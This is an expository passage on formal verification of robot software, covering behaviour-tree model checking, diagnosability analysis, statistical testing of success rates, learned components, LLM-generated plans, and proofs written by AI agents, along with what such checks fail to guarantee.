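Many robots now use behaviour trees for this layer of their software. The program runs through the tree from the root at regular intervals, called ticks. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a selector tries them in order until one succeeds. Any node can also report that it is still running, and the tree then returns to it at a later tick.

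Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, take the same approach as Simmons and his co-authors. Their tool translates a behaviour tree into a model, and nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV, checks it for CTL and other properties. BehaVerify expresses the result of a whole tick as a set of formulas and treats the tick as one step, whereas the obvious translation makes each visit to a node a separate step and gives nodes status variables, as the TDL models did. BehaVerify needs no status variables, much as the modified SMV dropped redundant variables from the propellant plant model.

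On an artificial tree with 263 nodes, the obvious translation took 53 seconds to check a CTL property, while BehaVerify's took 0.11 seconds. On larger trees, the obvious translation hit the five-minute limit, but BehaVerify checked one with 2,055 nodes in 2.24 seconds. BehaVerify's shortcut works because only one node is active at a time and the surroundings do not change during a tick. TDL tasks run concurrently, so the shortcut would not carry over to them directly. BehaVerify also does not support truly parallel nodes and has no built-in way to specify how long a node takes.

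Serbinowska and colleagues used BehaVerify to recreate a published drone controller and found a serious flaw. When the battery is low, the drone starts flying to another place. If the battery then becomes critical, the tree resumes the flight without checking the battery again, and the drone fails to land. The original developers had not written a property about the battery, so their own tool did not check for this flaw. That tool also timed out on a simpler check of the drone's height, which BehaVerify completed in 87 seconds.

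Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues' *AS2FM* (2025) reports nearly the same mistake in an assembly robot. The robot's tree checked whether a block had fallen from the gripper only before the robot began to move it, so it missed blocks that fell later. Replacing the sequence node with one that keeps repeating the check fixed this. Their model includes the robot's other software and its surroundings as well as the tree, but their checker samples runs instead of searching them all.

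Some trees now contain neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, then listed each network's output for all 10,000 combinations of position and goal so that nuXmv could treat the network as a table. Both networks always avoided the obstacles. The one with perfect accuracy on its training data also always reached the goal, but the one with 99.95% accuracy could get stuck repeating an action that brought the drone no closer.

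*Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes another approach, which is to generate the tree from its requirements so that it is correct by construction. Language models can also write robot missions, as in the farm-robot system of *As You Wish* (2026), where the process includes a check with SPIN and a compiler turns the mission into a behaviour tree. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no study that had model-checked realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. It also points out that static analysis, which examines a plan before it runs, cannot cover plans that an agent makes as it goes along.

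## What a passed check guarantees about a robot, and what it leaves unproved

When SMV reports that a property is true, it has considered every execution of the translated model and found that the property holds. That is a mathematical fact about the model. It carries over to the robot only under four conditions:

- The translation is faithful, so the model behaves as the program does.
- The interpreter or compiler runs the program as the translator assumes.
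- The C++ code inside each task behaves as the model assumes, for example by finishing eventually.
- The formula says what the engineer meant.

Suppose SMV has verified that a delivery robot's tasks never deadlock and never use the camera at the same time. On its way to a guest, the robot comes to a closed glass door. Its laser scanner detects objects by the light they reflect, but most of the beam goes through the glass, so the software registers an open corridor and the robot drives into the door. SMV's result is still correct for the model, which represents going to a room only as a task that becomes active and is later completed. The model doesn't include the door or the laser, so no formula could be written about them.

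Some properties need a more faithful translation than others. If two tasks never share the camera in a model that includes everything the robot might do, they never share it on the robot either, even if the model also includes some impossible runs. The deadlock check is more demanding because it requires that both tasks can still finish. If a bug keeps the real tracking code from ever ending, the model still includes a run in which tracking ends, so the check passes.

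Simmons and colleagues could not be sure of the translation even for Livingstone, whose models closely resemble SMV's. They had difficulty understanding exactly how its engine worked, and researchers at Ames were still trying to define this formally. Engineers who write the model before the code have the reverse problem. They must ensure that the code matches the model, and *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) still lists how to do this as an open question.

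### Pecheur's cautions

In August 2000, Pecheur warned against treating model checking as proof that a design is correct. He thought it was better at proving systems wrong. An engineer can trace a reported error to either the design or the model, but if the checker finds no error, some doubt remains. A property that holds for four components may also fail for five. For instance, four robots with four charging points never have to compete for one, but five might.

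Even a correct model in a sound reasoning engine can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Engines take shortcuts to answer in time, so they may miss the right explanation, and sometimes the sensors provide too little information to find it. Systems that learn can also change their behaviour after the check. Pecheur suggested verifying each change on board before it takes effect, but recognised that the check would have very little time and memory.

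He answered his own doubts by arguing that model checking is valuable as a debugging tool, because it can find errors before there is any code to test, when they are easier to fix. He pointed to Silicon Graphics, which had used a related technique to design chips that worked on the first fabrication run, something the company had never managed before. This is a convincing reason to run the checker. The contradictory guards in the two robots' Livingstone models, for example, were worth fixing whether or not anyone ever verified the rest of either robot. But the argument gives no reason to trust a robot because it passed the check.

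### Running the real diagnosis engine

Pecheur also planned a compromise between testing and model checking, in which a tool would run the real engine but explore its possible runs systematically. Lindsey and Pecheur (2004), in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, describe the result. An engineer writes a script of commands and faults, and the tool repeats this cycle:

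1. It takes the next event from the script and applies it to a simulator of the device.
2. If the event is a command, it also informs the diagnosis engine. It keeps faults hidden.
3. It passes the simulated sensor readings to the engine, which updates its list of possible explanations.
4. It compares these explanations with the faults that are really present in the simulator.

The tool saves the state before each cycle so that it can return and try another branch. A script with three commands in a fixed order and one of three faults before, between or after them covers 12 runs, since each fault can occur in four places.

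Lindsey and Pecheur tried this on the propulsion system of the X-34, using a script that led to 10,216 states. At first, the tool reported an error whenever none of the explanations matched the actual faults. It produced 9,621 reports, all but 137 of them trivial. A valve stuck closed, for example, has no visible effect until someone tries to open it. They then limited the reports to cases where every explanation included a fault that had not occurred. Only five remained, all worth investigating. But under this narrower rule, the tool never reports an error when the engine wrongly lists "no fault" as a possibility, however dangerous the fault it missed.

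In one of the five cases, a helium valve stayed open after a command to close, and Livingstone wrongly diagnosed a fault in the sensor that reports the valve's position. Specialists fixed the diagnosis by retuning the fault probabilities in the model. In another experiment, the tool exposed a bug in the engine itself, which did not properly restore its constraints when it returned to a saved state. SMV could not have shown either problem, because it never ran the engine.

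Because the tool ran real code, it covered only about 52 states a minute, and the full script took more than three hours. The modified SMV, by comparison, could process the propellant plant's 10<sup>55</sup> states in minutes. The simulator was also a second copy of Livingstone using the same model as the engine under test, so any error in the model of the X-34 affected both, and the two still agreed. Lindsey and Pecheur acknowledged that such inaccuracies are a main source of problems, and were looking into using a separate NASA simulator.

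### Faults that look the same

No diagnosis system can distinguish two faults that produce the same readings. In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003) showed how to search for such cases while engineers are still designing the device. A device is diagnosable if an ideal diagnosis system could always infer the required information from the commands and sensor readings. It is not diagnosable if it has a critical pair, meaning two runs with the same commands and readings that differ in that information.

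For example, a stuck valve and a broken flow sensor both produce an "off" reading after a command to open the valve. If the spacecraft must switch to a backup valve in the first case and do nothing in the second, the two runs are a critical pair.

To find critical pairs, the researchers put two copies of the device in one model and require them to have the same commands and readings, but let their hidden states differ. They then use the model checker to test whether one copy can have a stuck valve while the other has a working one. The CTL property is AG ¬(valve<sub>1</sub> = stuck closed ∧ valve<sub>2</sub> = open). Because the model contains both copies, a single counterexample shows both runs. The Kennedy engineers had to reconstruct these runs by hand for their dependency check.

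The engineer might then add a pressure sensor beyond the valve. This would distinguish the two runs unless the pressure sensor also failed, and the engineer can decide whether that double fault is likely enough to matter. Pecheur later reported that NuSMV analysed large Livingstone models of space vehicles for diagnosability within seconds. Passing this check shows that the information needed for a diagnosis is available, but not that Livingstone will use it correctly, so engineers still need to test Livingstone itself.

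### Testing a probability

A hotel may want its robot to deliver a newspaper within five minutes at least 95% of the time. The TDL translator could not express the five-minute limit because it left out clock time, and SMV cannot represent how often something happens. Simmons worked on both problems with Håkan Younes, also at Carnegie Mellon. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), they replaced the exhaustive search with repeated simulation and a statistical test.

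The user chooses a threshold, here 0.95, and a margin around it, here 0.01. The test then distinguishes a success rate of at least 0.96 from one of at most 0.94. If the true rate lies between these, either answer is acceptable. The user also limits the probability of rejecting a robot that is good enough and the probability of accepting one that is not, here to 0.01 each.

After each simulated delivery, the test calculates how probable the results so far would be at a rate of 0.94, divided by how probable they would be at 0.96. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979, and a failure multiplies it by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. The test accepts the robot once the ratio is at most 0.01/0.99, which is 1/99, and rejects it once the ratio reaches 99. (The paper prints these two rules the wrong way round.)

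| Successes | Failures | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.122 | continue |
| 219 | 0 | 0.0099 | accept |
| 219 | 1 | 0.0149 | continue |
| 238 | 1 | 0.0100 | accept |
| 0 | 12 | 130 | reject |

The fastest way for a robot to be accepted is to succeed 219 times in a row, and each failure adds about 19 to the successes required. A robot with a true success rate of 0.96 needs about 1,100 runs on average, and one at exactly 0.95 needs about 2,400. Clearly good or clearly bad robots need far fewer, which is the advantage of deciding after every run instead of fixing the number of runs in advance.

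The method can handle systems far too complicated for SMV because it needs only a program that generates sample runs. But the 1% error rates cover only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not errors in the simulator. If the simulator treats glass doors as solid walls that reflect the laser, the robot may pass all 219 simulated deliveries and still hit a real glass door.

### Surroundings and learned components

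Twenty years after Simmons and his co-authors set the environment aside, Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, called it arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying robots. A robot can fail because of the "reality gap", the difference between the world and the designers' model of it. However, Luckcuck also cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. The study covered only one robot and bugs the team had already noticed, but it suggests that a poor model of the world can still expose many software faults.

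One way to reduce the gap is to build the model from what the robot currently senses. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, put a small model checker on a wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the checker searches possible sequences of turns and straight stretches for a counterexample to the claim that no safe sequence exists. That counterexample is a safe sequence, which the robot uses as its plan.

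Each plan took less than 22 milliseconds, within the 100-millisecond limit. An earlier system that used SPIN for a simulated car had needed about three seconds, nearly all for compiling the model and passing messages. In two five-minute runs around a small enclosure, the robot hit nothing, while a version that could plan only one step ahead collided six times.

Chandler and colleagues also prove informally that the robot cannot get trapped turning back and forth in a corner and that no obstacle enters a safe zone around it while it drives straight. The proofs assume that the surroundings do not move and that the robot does not drift sideways. Only things the laser detects count as obstacles, so the proofs do not rule out a collision with the glass door. The robot had no destination to reach, and it could in theory get stuck in other loops.

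Components that learn from data are harder to check because they can have too many possible inputs to list. The drone networks that Serbinowska and colleagues listed as tables had only 10,000 possible inputs, but there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. Some researchers instead measure how often the component is wrong and include that uncertainty in a model of the whole system. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes this being done for mobile robot controllers and for a system that monitors drivers' attention. The accuracy of the result then depends on whether the measured error rate still applies where the robot works. For example, a door detector tested in offices with wooden doors may do much worse in a hotel lobby.

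*ROVER* (2025) tests the behaviour of learned robot controllers from the outside, against rules about time and order. After the researchers used the results to retrain a controller, a real TurtleBot3, a small research robot, took a smoother path to its goal. But it turned more often than in simulation, even though the researchers had halved its speed.

Another option is to leave the learned parts unverified and use a simpler safety function to control them. *Safe-ROS* (2025) did this for an inspection robot and model-checked the safety function against its formal requirements. The operating system and the software container it ran in remained unverified, and the safety function still relied on sensor data that no one can predict exactly. For robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) found that formal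 guarantees are difficult to add afterwards. Operators often rely on lower speeds, restricted areas and human supervision instead.

### Plans written by language models

A language model can also do the translator's job. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 turn plans written in English into NuSMV models and formulas for the plans' goals. NuSMV then checked whether each plan was valid. This method gave no usable answer for 6.9% of the plans, mainly because of faulty syntax, and gave the correct answer for 95.9% of the rest. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when the researchers asked it directly whether each plan was valid.

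An engineer can inspect the model used in the formal check. But some of GPT-5's models passed even though they did not fully reflect the plan's intent, so the check verified something other than the intended plan. The translators that Simmons and his co-authors built apply fixed rules, so an engineer who finds a mistake can correct it for every future program, whereas a language model may make a new mistake each time.

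Asking a model to review its own plan is no substitute, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes. The farm-robot system in *As You Wish* uses a second language model to write the logical conditions that the mission must satisfy. This makes the same misreading less likely to end up in both the mission and the check, although both models could still misread an ambiguous request.

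In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University doctoral dissertation, Quartey (2026) tries to make these misunderstandings visible. One of his systems turns a spoken-style instruction into formal constraints and lets the user inspect that interpretation. Another updates the robot's three-dimensional map after the robot moves something. In a third, learned skills predict their own effects, such as whether an object will be in place, so a planner can monitor progress and revise its plan. Quartey claims only that people can assess such robots under the assumptions of their models, the same limit that applied to SMV in 2000.

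### Cheaper proofs

Simmons and his co-authors left verifying the interpreter to its designers, who could do it once for everybody. Few designers did, because people had to write the proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now write such proofs, with better results than systems built specially for proving.

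*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the most relevant test. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Like the Remote Agent's executive, xv6 runs many activities at once and coordinates them with locks. The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A program called Rocq checks the proofs, so the researchers did not need to read them. They had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

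The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers every order in which the processor cores can act, and the work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. This is strong evidence that verifying a robot's interpreter has become practical. But the theorem only limits which outputs the system may produce and does not require it to produce any. A kernel whose processes had all deadlocked would satisfy it, so a proof of this kind would not have ruled out the Remote Agent's failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that every process keeps making progress.

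Some researchers expect proofs to become the normal way to assure software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software written and proved by AI agents, suggests that people may soon ask whether they can do without verification. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed AI agents through 2,087 code changes in 37 days, and no incorrect proof entered the record. It argues that proof is necessary because AI programmers work fast, make mistakes, and produce more than any human could review.

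The same two projects show where errors remain. In the second, the errors were in the design and in the statements to be proved. In the first, the prover missed a defect in an encryption routine because the published standard was not machine-readable. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) points out that a proof always concerns models of the program, the property and the environment, and that Microsoft's SLAM project spent decades building and maintaining a model of the operating system to verify device drivers. An operating system is at least designed by people and has source code, unlike a robot's physical surroundings. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) identifies uncertainty about the real world as a major obstacle to using formally generated robot controllers outside simulation.

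The sceptics have the better case on physical safety. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an official, machine-readable description of the processor, and even that contained a bug, which they found during the proof. No such description exists for a hotel corridor. If someone wrote one and left out a glass door, the omission would make the proof easier instead of causing it to fail, because the robot would have one less obstacle to avoid.
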